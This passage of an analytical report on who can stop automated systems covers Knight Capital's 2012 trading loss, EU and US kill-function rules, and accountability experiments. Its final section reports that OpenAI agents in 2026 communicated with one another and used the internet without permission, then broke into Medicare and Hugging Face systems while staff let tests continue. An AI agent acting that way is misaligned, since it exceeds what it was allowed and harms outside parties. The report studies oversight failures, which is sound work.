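Allegheny could compare reports that score 17 with those that score 18, since the families should be very similar and only the second group gets the default. This would measure the combined effect of the default, its label and the written reasons, but not the effect of authority, because the supervisor has authority in both groups. To test authority, the county could let randomly chosen screeners override the low-risk default without asking a supervisor. If they chose badly, the main harm would be some unnecessary investigations.

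## Automated trading: who can stop the system, and how fast they can be reached

A call screener in Allegheny County can wait for a supervisor because nothing happens to the report until the supervisor decides, but trading software keeps buying and selling while people look for someone to ask. On 1 August 2012, a faulty program at Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, traded for about 45 minutes before the firm stopped it. Knight lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute.

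### How Knight's software failed

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, reconstructed the failure in a 2013 order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Its SMARS router received "parent" orders and sent smaller "child" orders to exchanges until it had bought or sold the full amount. The New York Stock Exchange planned to start a programme for small investors' orders on 1 August, and Knight wrote new SMARS code so that its customers could take part.

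Knight meant the new code to replace an old function called Power Peg, which it had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. Power Peg originally counted the shares it traded and stopped when it had filled the parent order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of SMARS and did not retest Power Peg. The new code reused a flag (a yes-or-no setting) that had once switched Power Peg on.

From 27 July, Knight installed the new code in stages on its eight SMARS servers, but a technician missed one. Nobody checked the work, and no written procedure required a check. On 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag started Power Peg, which now had no working counter and kept sending child orders after filling the parent order.

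SMARS turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, involving over 397 million shares. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks, and in the other 74 it had sold about $3.15 billion more than it had bought. Other investors were affected too, as the price of 37 of the stocks moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half the trading.

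### The warnings Knight received

Knight had a warning before the market opened at 9:30 a.m. At about 8:01, as SMARS was processing some early orders, an internal system began sending automatic emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of them to a group of staff before the open. The SEC does not identify the recipients or their jobs. Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. Nobody acted on them before the open or used them later to find the cause.

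When trading started, senior staff saw large positions building up in an account with a $2 million limit. The monitoring program raised no alert and did not display the limit, so users had to know it already. The program also fell behind when trading was heavy. The account collected trades from several sources, which made it hard to tell quickly where the positions came from.

Knight had no procedures to guide staff in a serious incident or to halt SMARS when it behaved abnormally. It relied mainly on its technology team, who looked for the fault while the system kept trading. In one attempted fix, Knight removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, and those servers then started running Power Peg as well.

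An earlier accident could have led Knight to look at its controls more widely. In October 2011 one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to generate live prices, which cost nearly $7.5 million. The right people learned of the fault, but the repair was too narrow. Knight changed that system and added an item to a checklist, but did not consider whether other systems could send erroneous orders.

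### What each minute of escalation costs

Let $r$ be the rate of loss while the system runs. The total loss $L$ depends on how long people take to notice the fault, reach a decider, decide and act:

$$L = r\,(t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{reach}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{act}})$$

Knight lost $460 million in 45 minutes, an average of about $10.2 million a minute. The table rounds this to $10 million and uses invented times for three overseers who differ only in how long they take to reach someone with authority.

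| | Can stop the system herself | Decider across the room | Decider 15 minutes away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | 2 min | 2 min | 2 min |
| Reach a decider | 0 min | 1 min | 15 min |
| Decide | 2 min | 2 min | 2 min |
| Act | 1 min | 1 min | 1 min |
| Total | 5 min | 6 min | 20 min |
| Loss | $50 million | $60 million | $200 million |

Escalating to someone 15 minutes away adds $150 million to the loss, quadrupling it, while escalating to someone across the room adds only $10 million, or a little more if that person asks questions before deciding. These figures are rough because Knight's loss did not build up evenly. The failed repair made the problem worse partway through, and the final amount depended on the prices at which Knight could close its positions.

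The SEC's findings suggest that Knight spent much of the 45 minutes in which it lost $460 million working out what was wrong, which the formula counts as deciding. Senior staff had seen the positions at the open, so reaching a manager may have taken little time, and the loss should not be blamed on a failure to do so. The SEC does not break down the 45 minutes or say who eventually stopped the orders. The technology team evidently could change live servers, and a change made the problem worse. Staff had no rule for when to stop the system before diagnosing the problem, so more authority might not have helped them.

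### When escalation is good enough

Before 9:30, Knight could have escalated at almost no cost because the faulty server had not yet begun the trades that caused the loss, so $r$ was close to zero. Someone who read the first email at 8:01 could have spent 15 minutes reaching a decider and still had more than an hour to take SMARS offline. After the open, the same 15 minutes would have cost about $150 million. An adequate reporting arrangement can therefore become disastrously slow once trading opens.

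Escalating to someone with authority to decide is enough if the organisation can hold the output until that person answers, or if the harm builds up slowly and can be reversed. Allegheny can hold the output while its screeners wait for an answer, although a child may be in danger if the wait is long. A lender can often reverse the harm of a refusal, because the applicant can usually still use a loan that arrives a day late. Escalation is not enough when serious harm will occur before the decider can respond. This happened at Knight, which could not simply take back trades that other investors had already made with it.

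A decider may also prevent needless stops, which have a cost of their own. SMARS handled roughly 1% or more of all trading in US-listed shares, so switching it off would have left many customers' orders waiting. Let $p$ be the probability that an alarm is genuine, $C$ the cost of a needless stop, and $t$ the extra time that escalation takes. Suppose the overseer would stop the system at every alarm, while the decider always judges correctly. Escalation then costs less on average if

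$$p\,r\,t < (1-p)\,C$$

If one alarm in ten is genuine, $r$ is $10 million a minute and $t$ is 15 minutes, the left side is $15 million. Escalating is worthwhile only if a needless stop costs more than about $17 million. If the decider can be reached in one minute, the threshold falls to about $1.1 million. Deciders also make mistakes, which weakens the case for waiting for them.

The average time to reach a decider can also mislead. Suppose the decider answers within one minute nine times out of ten, but takes an hour the tenth time because she is on a plane. The average is just under seven minutes, but the wait would cost $600 million in one emergency out of ten. A deputy who can always answer would remove most of that risk.

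An organisation can also let the overseer stop the system alone but have a more senior person decide when to restart it. This suits systems where a short stop costs little compared with a delay in stopping. It is less suitable where stopping is dangerous, for example if it leaves a firm holding risky positions that its software would otherwise have sold.

### The EU's kill-function rules

The EU has since written detailed rules on who must be able to reach whom. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) contains these rules and has applied since January 2018 to investment firms that use algorithms to trade. Its preamble does not mention Knight. The AI Act's duty to give overseers authority does not cover trading, because trading is not currently one of the Act's high-risk uses.

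Under Article 12, a firm must be able to cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on trading venues immediately in an emergency. The regulation calls this "kill functionality". The firm must also be able to identify which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order, so that it can cancel the right ones.

Article 2(2) requires compliance staff, who check that the firm follows the rules, to have contact "at all times" with the people who have access to the kill function, or to have "direct access" to it themselves. The condition in ISO/IEC 38507 can also be met in either of two ways, but contact at all times is a stronger requirement than knowing whom to ask.

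The sentence ends awkwardly with "and to those who are responsible for each trading system or algorithm", which grammatically seems to belong with direct access. On a literal reading, only officers with direct access to the kill function would also need to be able to reach those people. Requiring this of every officer makes more sense, because an officer who has to ask for a stop may need to find out what the algorithm is doing. Article 2(1) partly resolves the ambiguity by requiring continuous contact between compliance staff and people with detailed technical knowledge.

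A compliance officer with access to the kill function may still lack permission to use it. Article 14 requires the firm to have a policy on its use but does not say that a compliance officer may activate it on her own judgement. Article 3 gives risk and compliance staff enough authority to "challenge" the people responsible for algorithmic trading when it causes disorderly conditions or looks like market abuse, but a trader could hear the challenge and carry on. A firm that wants the officer to be able to stop trading should write that into the policy.

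Other articles address the rest of the delay. The table sets them beside what the SEC found at Knight.

| Part of the delay | Knight in 2012 | EU requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | No automatic alerts about its exposure | Real-time alerts within five seconds (Article 16) |
| Reach a decider | Senior staff saw the positions, but the time taken to reach a decider is unknown | Contact at all times (Article 2) and regular tests of communication channels (Article 16) |
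| Decide | No guidance on when to disconnect | A policy on using the kill function (Article 14) |
| Act | No procedure for halting SMARS | Immediate cancellation of orders (Article 12) and arrangements for shutting down a system (Article 14) |

Tests of communication channels must cover contact outside trading hours, so that in an emergency people with "the adequate level of authority may reach each other in time". The trader in charge and a separate risk function must both monitor trading as it happens, and the risk staff must not report to the trader.

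A kill function alone would have done little for Knight. Cancelling unexecuted orders does not undo completed trades, and SMARS would have kept sending new orders until Knight shut down the router. The shutdown arrangements in Article 14 therefore matter as much as the order cancellation in Article 12. Article 14 requires firms to be able to shut down their systems without disrupting the market, and to test their arrangements every year.

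The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, told firms in *Kill functionality* (2017) that a single decision must be enough to withdraw all orders, or any subset of them, immediately. A firm with several systems can combine switches and procedures to do this, and does not need one button that cancels everything. If five desk heads each have to agree before their own desk stops, the firm would not seem to meet this standard, even if all five are in the room.

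Trading venues provide a backup under *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584*. A venue must operate its own kill function and use it when a member firm asks because the firm is technically unable to delete its own orders. The venue must also use it when the order book contains erroneous duplicate orders, so its staff may be able to help even if nobody at the firm has noticed the problem.

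### The US market access rule

The US already had a market access rule when Knight failed. The SEC adopted it in 2010, and brokers had to comply with most of it from July 2011. The rule (Code of Federal Regulations, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5*, 2011) concentrates on automatic limits. A broker's controls must reject orders that would take the firm or a customer over a preset credit or capital threshold, and orders that appear erroneous or duplicated. The financial controls must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", and the broker's chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply with the rule.

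The 2011 text requires supervisory procedures reasonably designed to manage the risks of trading, but it does not mention a kill function or require staff to be in contact with anyone. The SEC found that Knight had broken this general requirement partly by failing to guide its employees' response to incidents. An American broker may therefore need a rule for disconnecting a faulty system, although the broker must decide who applies it.

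Automatic limits remove the time needed to reach a decider. Knight built up $6.65 billion in unwanted positions, long and short combined, in 45 minutes, or about $148 million a minute. At that average rate, the account with the $2 million limit would have reached it in about a second. Even a $100 million limit would have stopped the trading in about 40 seconds if Knight had linked it to order entry. Since Knight eventually lost about 7% of the value of its positions, a $100 million position might have cost it $7 million. The overseer in the first column of the earlier table, who had full authority and took only five minutes, would have lost $50 million.

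For a system this fast, it is best for software to stop it and for people to decide whether it may restart. Article 15 of the EU regulation requires something similar. After a set number of repeated executions of a strategy, the system must switch itself off until a designated staff member re-enables it.

People still need authority to intervene, because a limit only catches the kind of fault that someone thought to measure. Knight had an automatic cap on how far an order's price could be from the market price, but it did not apply to the 212 orders, which Knight had received before the open for the opening auction. The firm's compliance reviewers had missed such gaps because they mostly confirmed that existing controls worked and did not consider what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. In March 2012 the chief executive had signed a certificate stating that Knight had "processes" to comply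 with the rule. The wording was a drafting error, and he believed he was certifying that Knight complied.

Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case, the SEC's first enforcement action under the rule (SEC, 2013). The penalty was small compared with the trading loss, which already gave brokers a strong reason to improve their controls.

### What supervisors have found since

The UK kept its own version of the EU regulation after leaving the EU. The UK's markets regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), examined ten firms that trade with their own money in its *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025). All ten had adequate automatic controls on orders, and most understood their obligations well. The weaknesses were largely in what people knew and who was responsible.

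Compliance staff at some firms lacked the technical knowledge to challenge how algorithms were trading. They may be able to reach the person with the kill function directly but not know when to call. Some firms had not documented who owned the controls on orders, or their lists of algorithms did not say who was approved to operate each one. In an emergency, either gap could delay finding someone with the authority to decide.

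The FCA did not report how many firms had each weakness, and its published findings do not cover the kill function or how long people took to reach each other. In its reply to a freedom of information request, *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), the FCA said it had asked two of the firms for attestations (formal assurances) to make sure they made progress. It had sent no further data requests since the review, though only a few weeks had passed.

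ESMA and national regulators checked firms' automatic controls in 2024, two years after a flash crash in Nordic markets. According to ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), most firms had built the controls into their trading and risk management, but how they applied and governed them varied and was "not always robust". These findings, like the FCA's review, suggest that firms have handled the technical part of the rules more consistently than the question of who is in charge.

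FINRA, the US brokers' self-regulatory body, has found similar problems. Its *Market Access Rule* describes firms that set unreasonable thresholds or relied on vendors' tools without understanding how they worked. Some let a trading venue set their limits, which breaks the requirement of direct and exclusive control. The rule still had its own section in FINRA's *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025).

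None of this evidence shows how long it takes to reach someone who can stop the system, which is the figure the escalation formula needs most. Firms in the EU could easily record this time, because they already have to test their communication channels. A test at an unannounced hour, timed from the alert to when the decider could have stopped trading, would be more informative than a list of phone numbers.

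The requirement for a kill function seems to have changed little. Better Regulation's legal database entry, *Article 12 Kill functionality*, lists no known changes to the version that has applied since 3 January 2018. In the UK, the FCA has proposed moving provisions for trading venues into its own rulebook, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *UK FCA consults on equity market transparency and considers market structure developments*.

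Under ESMA's non-binding 2026 briefing, a firm that buys its trading algorithms from a supplier should have the "unconditional capacity" to monitor, suspend or terminate the trading without the supplier's consent or help. Otherwise, even an overseer with full authority inside her own firm would have to escalate to the supplier, and her firm could keep losing money while she waited for the supplier to respond.

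## Experiments on discretion and on having to answer for a decision

Knight's traders and Poland's counsellors worked in such different conditions that comparing them can't show how much their behaviour depended on authority or a reporting line. An experiment can change one condition and hold the rest fixed. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) ran a large experiment on professionals who were free to reject a system's advice. Psychologists have also tested how people use automation when they expect to have to justify their decisions.

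### The Joint Research Centre's experiment

*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with 1,411 hiring and lending professionals in Germany and Italy. In the summer of 2023, each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. About a third decided alone. Another third saw grades from a "fair" system that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest saw grades from a "generic" system that used both and favoured men and, less strongly, Germans.

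The applicants came from a group of 528 members of the public. Earlier that year, they had spent five minutes adding up sets of four numbers, and had decided how much of a 100-point loan they would repay after it grew to 300 points. A hiring professional earned 4 points for each correct sum by the person she hired, minus a 100-point wage, and a lender earned whatever the borrower repaid. A hundred points were worth €4.30. The researchers trained the systems on the applicants' results. The fair system ignored gender and nationality, which made it less accurate. It was right in 84.5% of cases, while the generic system was right in 91.7% of lending cases and 91.3% of hiring cases.

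Participants had full authority to decide, and the researchers told all of them that they were free to disregard the grades. They also had unusually good information. The researchers told them whether their system took account of gender and nationality, and warned users of the generic system that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

### What participants did with the advice

Participants mostly disregarded the systems' advice. Even when the system rated one applicant two grades above the other, the largest gap in the experiment, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Contrary to the researchers' prediction, they were no more likely to follow the fair system than the generic one. But neither system influenced choices much, which left little room for a difference between them, so the result is only weak evidence that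 professionals don't care whether advice is fair.

Ignoring the advice cost them money, as the average results show.

| | No AI | Fair system | Generic system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lending: points repaid by chosen applicants | 109.1 | 107.2 | 109.8 |
| Lending: points repaid by recommended applicants | – | 114.9 | 119.8 |
| Hiring: correct sums by chosen applicants | 59.1 | 59.9 | 59.9 |
| Hiring: correct sums by recommended applicants | – | 61.2 | 64.8 |

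Participants without AI did about as well as chance, and those with AI did no better. The advantage of following the advice is probably overstated, because the researchers had no separate set of applicants to test the systems on.

Without AI, participants chose a woman over an otherwise identical man about 54% of the time, although 51% had said beforehand that they preferred men. They were also about 3.5 percentage points less likely to choose an applicant from the other country. These effects are small, and the applicants' characteristics together explained only about 3% of the variation in choices.

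The fair system removed the preference for women but left German participants' preference for Germans unchanged. The generic system made participants less likely to choose Italians, especially among Italian participants, who had shown no such bias on their own. Its effect on gender bias is less certain. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a conference paper by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues on the same experiment, reports that the generic system turned a bias against men into a bias against women. The detailed results in the JRC report show that reversal only among male participants. Both publications present these effects only in charts, not as numbers.

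The experiment also tested a less obvious worry, that a fair system could help a prejudiced person to discriminate more precisely. Gaudeul and colleagues illustrate it with a man who would produce work of quality 6 and a woman who would produce quality 7. The employer hires the man unless the woman seems at least two points better:

$$\text{hire the man if } q_F - q_M < 2$$

With perfect advice, the employer sees a gap of one and hires the man. Without advice, the employer might misjudge the man as a 5 and the woman as an 8, see a gap of three and hire the woman. The employer's poor judgement then protects her. But the experiment found no consistent sign of this effect. Participants' own preferences influenced their choices about equally with either system or with none.

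Afterwards, participants rated the two systems as equally fair, even though the researchers had told them which one discriminated. How much participants said they had relied on a system was also not significantly related to how often they had followed it. An organisation that surveys its reviewers about their use of AI may therefore learn little about how they actually use it.

### Authority without a mandate

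The finding that overseers put their employer's interests first comes from interviews after the experiment with 13 volunteers, seven of whom also joined group workshops. It does not come from the choices of the 1,411 participants, who had no employer in the experiment and earned points for themselves. Some interviewees said they would follow their company's instructions even if these favoured people with certain characteristics. "A bank is there to make money, not to help people," said a German banker. But an Italian recruiter said non-discrimination was now more or less an obligation in recruitment, so deferring to an employer can also make an overseer fairer.

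Most interviewees did not know whether their company had an organised way to prevent discrimination, especially by AI. They wanted clearer guidance on when to override, and feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well. The interviews are evidence that some professionals hold these attitudes, but a sample of 13 volunteers is not enough to estimate how common the attitudes are.

The participants in the experiment could reject every recommendation, but they lacked a mandate, because nobody had told them that preventing discrimination was their job. Their only reward was for picking applicants who performed well, and that reward slightly favoured the generic system, which discriminated. Following its advice instead of the fair system's would have earned a lender about 21 cents more on average, and a hiring professional about 62 cents more. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, the researchers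 had given participants causal power and knowledge but had done nothing to encourage fitting intentions.

The experiment therefore gives little support to the claim that people can't prevent discrimination when asked to. It suggests that people with authority but no mandate to prevent discrimination rely on their own preferences, and the interviews suggest they also rely on what they think their employer wants. A group instructed to avoid discrimination would have shown whether a mandate changes this.

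An employer who wants to give an overseer a mandate still has to decide what it should say. A recruiter could treat fairness as ignoring gender, or as hiring equal shares of equally qualified men and women, and these can require different decisions. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) raises the question of whether a deployer's overseer would have to follow the provider's interpretation of fairness. If she may use a different one, she and the provider can disagree about whether an output is wrong. Her employer should tell her which interpretation to apply, and to whom she should refer cases where it seems to give the wrong answer.

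Gaudeul and colleagues also held workshops with AI fairness experts and with Commission policymakers. The experts wanted people and systems to check and challenge each other. The report recommends that organisations monitor overrides and require reasons for them, because participants' own biases had shaped their decisions. But participants in the experiment could also discriminate by accepting the generic system's advice, and a rule like Poland's, which demanded reasons only for overrides, would not cover those decisions.

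### When expecting to justify a decision helps

Psychologists use "accountability" for the expectation that one may have to justify one's judgements or actions to someone else. A reporting line creates this expectation, so it can change a decision before the overseer has reported anything. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the research in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999). They concluded that only some kinds of accountability make people think harder and more self-critically. This is most likely when people learn, before forming an opinion, that they will answer to an audience

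- whose views they do not know;
- that is interested in accuracy;
- that cares about how they reached the decision more than about a particular outcome;
- that is reasonably well informed;
- that has a legitimate reason to ask.

These conditions mostly work by removing easier ways to satisfy the audience. If a reviewer knows that her manager trusts the software, she can most easily satisfy the manager by agreeing with it. If the manager knows little about the cases, the reviewer only needs an answer that sounds good. Timing matters because people who have already committed to a decision tend to look for reasons why they were right. A reviewer who learns of an audit a week after rejecting an application may defend that decision more skilfully without having made it any better.

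Thinking harder can also make decisions worse. Lerner and Tetlock describe experiments in which accountable people gave more weight to irrelevant information, perhaps because they did not want to seem to have overlooked it. A lending reviewer who expects to be questioned about a decision might give weight to an applicant's hobbies and pay less attention to his income.

According to Lerner and Tetlock, whom an overseer reports to affects her decisions. If she reports to the executive who bought the system and obviously wants it to succeed, she could be more deferential than if she had no reporting line. Allegheny's monthly meetings had a similar weakness, because staff thought they knew which answer the analytics team wanted.

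### Accuracy, speed and errors with automation

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick applied this research to automation in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000). Their participants did a simulated flying task with an automated aid that was usually right but sometimes failed. The researchers counted omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the aid did not point it out, and commission errors, in which a person follows the aid's instruction even though better information contradicts it.

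The researchers told some participants that they would answer for their overall performance, and others for the accuracy of their decisions. Both groups made fewer automation errors than people who did not expect to answer for anything. Accountability for response speed, or for a separate tracking task, did not bring the same improvement. People seem to have put their effort into whatever they expected to be asked about.

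That is a serious problem for an organisation that wants careful review but measures output. A reviewer whose manager asks every week how many files she closed, but only once a year how many errors she found, has a strong reason to hurry, as Robodebt's staff did under their targets. The JRC's participants said being correct mattered more to them than being fast, with an average of 3.3 on a scale from 1 to 4, but no manager was counting their decisions.

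Professionals may respond less than the participants in that experiment. In an earlier experiment with airline pilots, reported in *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that imposing accountability had no significant effect on performance. But pilots who reported feeling accountable were more likely to check the automation against other instruments, and made fewer errors. *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) also focused on people who felt accountable.

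Feeling accountable may not be what led pilots to check their instruments, since the researchers made the comparison after the fact and a conscientious pilot might do both. The lack of an effect from imposed accountability is also hard to interpret. Pilots already answer to their airline, and their own lives depend on the flight, so having to explain themselves to a researcher may have added almost nothing. Similarly, an employer whose reviewers already take their work seriously might see little benefit from adding another reporting requirement.

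These experiments are more than 25 years old, and their aids were much simpler than current AI systems. Wilkins, in a thesis at Arizona State University, thought there was surprisingly little research on accountability between people and automation. Newer experiments on AI advice don't necessarily fill this gap. *When Bias Backfires* (Kuhl and Bush, 2025) simulated hiring with biased recommendations and compared advice with and without explanations, while the JRC experiment varied the system. Neither compared participants who had to answer for their decisions with participants who did not.

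It would be worth testing directly whether having to give reasons still makes reviewers think when they use current systems. A language model can write a plausible justification for its own recommendation, and a reviewer could paste that text into her report. The requirement might then only make the report longer. But a written argument also gives her something specific to check, unlike a bare score.

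### Answering for the process or the outcome

Process accountability means that people must answer for how they reached a decision, including what evidence they looked at, which alternatives they considered and why they rejected them. Outcome accountability means that they must answer for how the decision turned out. In their review, Lerner and Tetlock favour process accountability.

Suppose a lender earns €1,000 if a loan is repaid and loses €5,000 if it is not. The software has refused an applicant, but the reviewer has good evidence that he is 90% likely to repay. The expected profit from approving the loan, in euros, is

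$$0.9 \times 1{,}000 - 0.1 \times 5{,}000 = 400$$

She should approve it. If she approves ten such loans, the lender can expect to earn €4,000, but there is a 65% chance that at least one borrower defaults, and under outcome accountability she would have to explain that default. If she upholds all ten refusals, the lender forgoes the €4,000 and nobody notices, because a refused applicant cannot default. Outcome accountability therefore gives her a good reason to agree with the software even when she knows it is wrong.

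Gaudeul and colleagues likewise point out that people rarely learn what would have happened if they had decided differently. The pressure can also discourage refusal. A child-welfare screener has more reason to fear dismissing a report than investigating one, because harm to a child is much more visible than an unnecessary investigation.

Process accountability protects the reviewer from blame for bad luck, but a careful process can still produce bad decisions, as averaging did in Robodebt even when it was done correctly. Reviewers can also learn to write files that look thorough. So the organisation still needs to examine outcomes, preferably over enough cases for luck to even out. If 1,000 borrowers each independently have a 10% chance of default, the number of defaults will fall between about 80 and 120 roughly 95% of the time. A total of 150 would be a good reason to investigate, but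 one default among ten loans is almost no evidence about the reviewer.

It is sensible for individual reviewers to answer for their process, and for the managers responsible for the system to answer for its results, including the reviewers' effect on them. Gaudeul and colleagues argue for monitoring the final decisions, after people have intervened, because a system that is fair in testing can still contribute to unfair decisions.

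### What laboratory tasks leave out

The JRC promised participants anonymity and no manager saw their choices, so nobody could lose a promotion by rejecting the system's advice. The hiring professionals earned an average bonus of €6.00 and the lenders €4.40. In accountability experiments, the audience is usually a researcher who has no power over participants' careers and whom they may never meet again.

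A reviewer at work often knows what her manager wants and depends on him for her next contract. Higher stakes could make her more careful or more ready to agree with him, and we can't reliably tell from laboratory results which effect would be larger. She has also had time to see what happened to colleagues who objected, whereas participants in the JRC's experiment made 12 choices in a single session.

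The evidence on junior staff is also limited, because only about 5% of the JRC's participants had nobody reporting to them. A junior clerk checking a system that her department head chose may behave quite differently from a manager, even with the same written authority.

An employer could study some of this by randomly assigning reviewers to report either to their own manager or to a separate unit, then comparing how many planted errors each group corrects. It could also vary whether reviewers have to explain only their overrides or a random sample of all their decisions. Fear of reprisal is much harder to test because an employer could not ethically threaten reviewers. Evidence on it has to come mainly from inquiries and interviews, as it did in Australia and Poland.

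## AI laboratories in 2026: who could stop an agent and who had to be told

Participants in the Joint Research Centre's experiment could take their time, because nothing happened until they chose an applicant. Staff at AI laboratories often oversee agents, which are AI systems that carry out long computer tasks by themselves and continue until someone stops them. In June and July 2026, agents that OpenAI was training or testing broke into systems at Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, and at Hugging Face, a US company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's staff had noticed warning signs weeks before the Hugging Face attack and let the tests continue. They discovered the Medicare breach only after it had happened, and the company then took four weeks to tell the Australian government.

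### Who decides at OpenAI

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a Safety Advisory Group of internal safety leaders assesses what a dangerous model can do and whether its safeguards are good enough, then makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone he designates, can approve or reject it. A board committee oversees the process, and the board can reverse the decision. The advisory group therefore can't stop the chief executive from releasing a model unless the board sides with the group.

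In May, OpenAI (2026) published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it meets California's law on frontier AI and the EU's code of practice. According to the framework, OpenAI may learn of a safety incident from its employees, automated monitoring, users, regulators or the press. Response teams then investigate the incident and, if necessary, contain it. In describing this process, OpenAI does not say who on a response team may stop a running model, or whose permission that person would need.

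That omission matters because the roles in the Preparedness Framework suit decisions about releasing a model, which a company can postpone while people deliberate. They are of little use to an engineer who gets an alert about a test at two in the morning. The governance framework also applies mainly to models OpenAI has released, and only sometimes to models it uses internally. Most of the attack on Hugging Face was carried out by an internal research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.

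OpenAI has since changed some of this. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* reports that the company decided in August to rewrite its Preparedness Framework. Under OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, a model needs a safety review before it can move from research to internal use, and from there to release. The Safety Advisory Group may review the result, and the board committee oversees it.

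### Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the EU code

Under the 2025 Responsible Scaling Policy of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether a model's safeguards were sufficient. Staff could anonymously report possible breaches of the policy to the officer, and a report about the officer's own conduct could go to a board member instead.

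The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework had internal councils approve the company's response when a model approached a dangerous level of capability. It named the councils but no individual who would decide. A council can consider a release carefully, but it is hard to convene during an emergency. Google DeepMind revises the framework often, so these details may have changed.

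The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Developers of the most capable models who sign it agree to define who oversees the risks, who manages them, who supports and monitors that work, and who gives the board assurance that it is adequate. Managing the risks includes managing the response to serious incidents, so signatories must put someone in charge of an incident. The code leaves each laboratory to decide whether the engineer on call may stop a test before that person answers.

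### The warnings before the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 gives the fullest account of what its staff knew and did. In late May an internal team saw agents communicating with one another and using the internet, neither of which OpenAI had allowed. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the significance of this was "not apparent" to the leaders who handled a later incident. OpenAI has not said whom the team told. The team may have told a manager who did not pass the information on, or it may have told no one.

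On 27 June a security tool raised an alert about suspicious activity in the research environment. Responders correctly traced it to agents taking a test of hacking skills but misjudged how serious it was, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

On 5 July, after a second alert, responders found that agents had compromised a software service inside OpenAI. The responders took the service offline that day and told its developer about the flaw on 6 July. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July, four days before the attack on Hugging Face.

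| Date | Who noticed | What people did | What OpenAI has not published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team | Observed the agents' behaviour | Whom the team told |
| 27 June | A security tool, then responders | Advised that the test could continue | Who received the advice and could have rejected it |
| 5–7 July | A monitoring system, then responders | Took the service offline, repaired it and resumed testing | Who approved the restart |
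| 16–17 July | Hugging Face, which disclosed an attack | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data were affected | Whether anyone suspected OpenAI's agents |
| 19–20 July | A security tool, then responders | Stopped the test and informed Hugging Face | Who gave the order |

OpenAI's account uses the word "advised", which leaves unclear who had the final say on 27 June. The remedy depends on the answer, which the account doesn't establish. The on-call staff may have had the authority to stop the test and chosen not to use it, in which case they needed a better rule for when to use it. Or they may have been advising a research team that had the final say, which would have left the decision with people who wanted the test results.

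According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the report shows that OpenAI missed several signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. The signs were less clear at the time. The on-call staff in June were dealing with a test that was supposed to involve hacking, so some alarming activity was normal, and nobody had reported a similar attack by a group of agents before.

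But the staff did not have to foresee the attack to stop the test. They had found agents working outside OpenAI's limits, and they had two weeks to ask someone more senior before the attack. Unlike at Knight Capital once the market had opened, escalating here would have had almost no downside except delaying the test.

### From the alert to a full shutdown

Hugging Face discovered the attack without OpenAI's help and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI's security tool raised the decisive alert on 19 July. On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among the files OpenAI's agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the attack. The companies then realised they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI publicly disclosed its involvement on 21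 July.

Once OpenAI understood the alert, it acted quickly. Responders began stopping the hacking test soon after they started to investigate, and on 20 July they blocked it from running at all. Teams from across the company reported regularly to executives during the response.

A person with full authority to stop a model still needs to know where it is running, and OpenAI took longer to find everything that needed stopping. By 23 July staff had reported that all work with the family of research models had stopped. On 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model involved and the models derived from it. On 29 July, nine days after making the connection, it found and shut down one more version from the same family.

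Outsiders have examined what the agents did more closely than what the staff did. For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI's offices studying the models' behaviour. Two of them work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July.

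That period begins on the day the tests resumed and ends six days before the decisive alert. It leaves out the team's observation in May, the advice of 27 June and the response after 19 July. The public has mainly OpenAI's own account of who could have stopped the agents and who knew enough to do so.

### The thirty-minute rule

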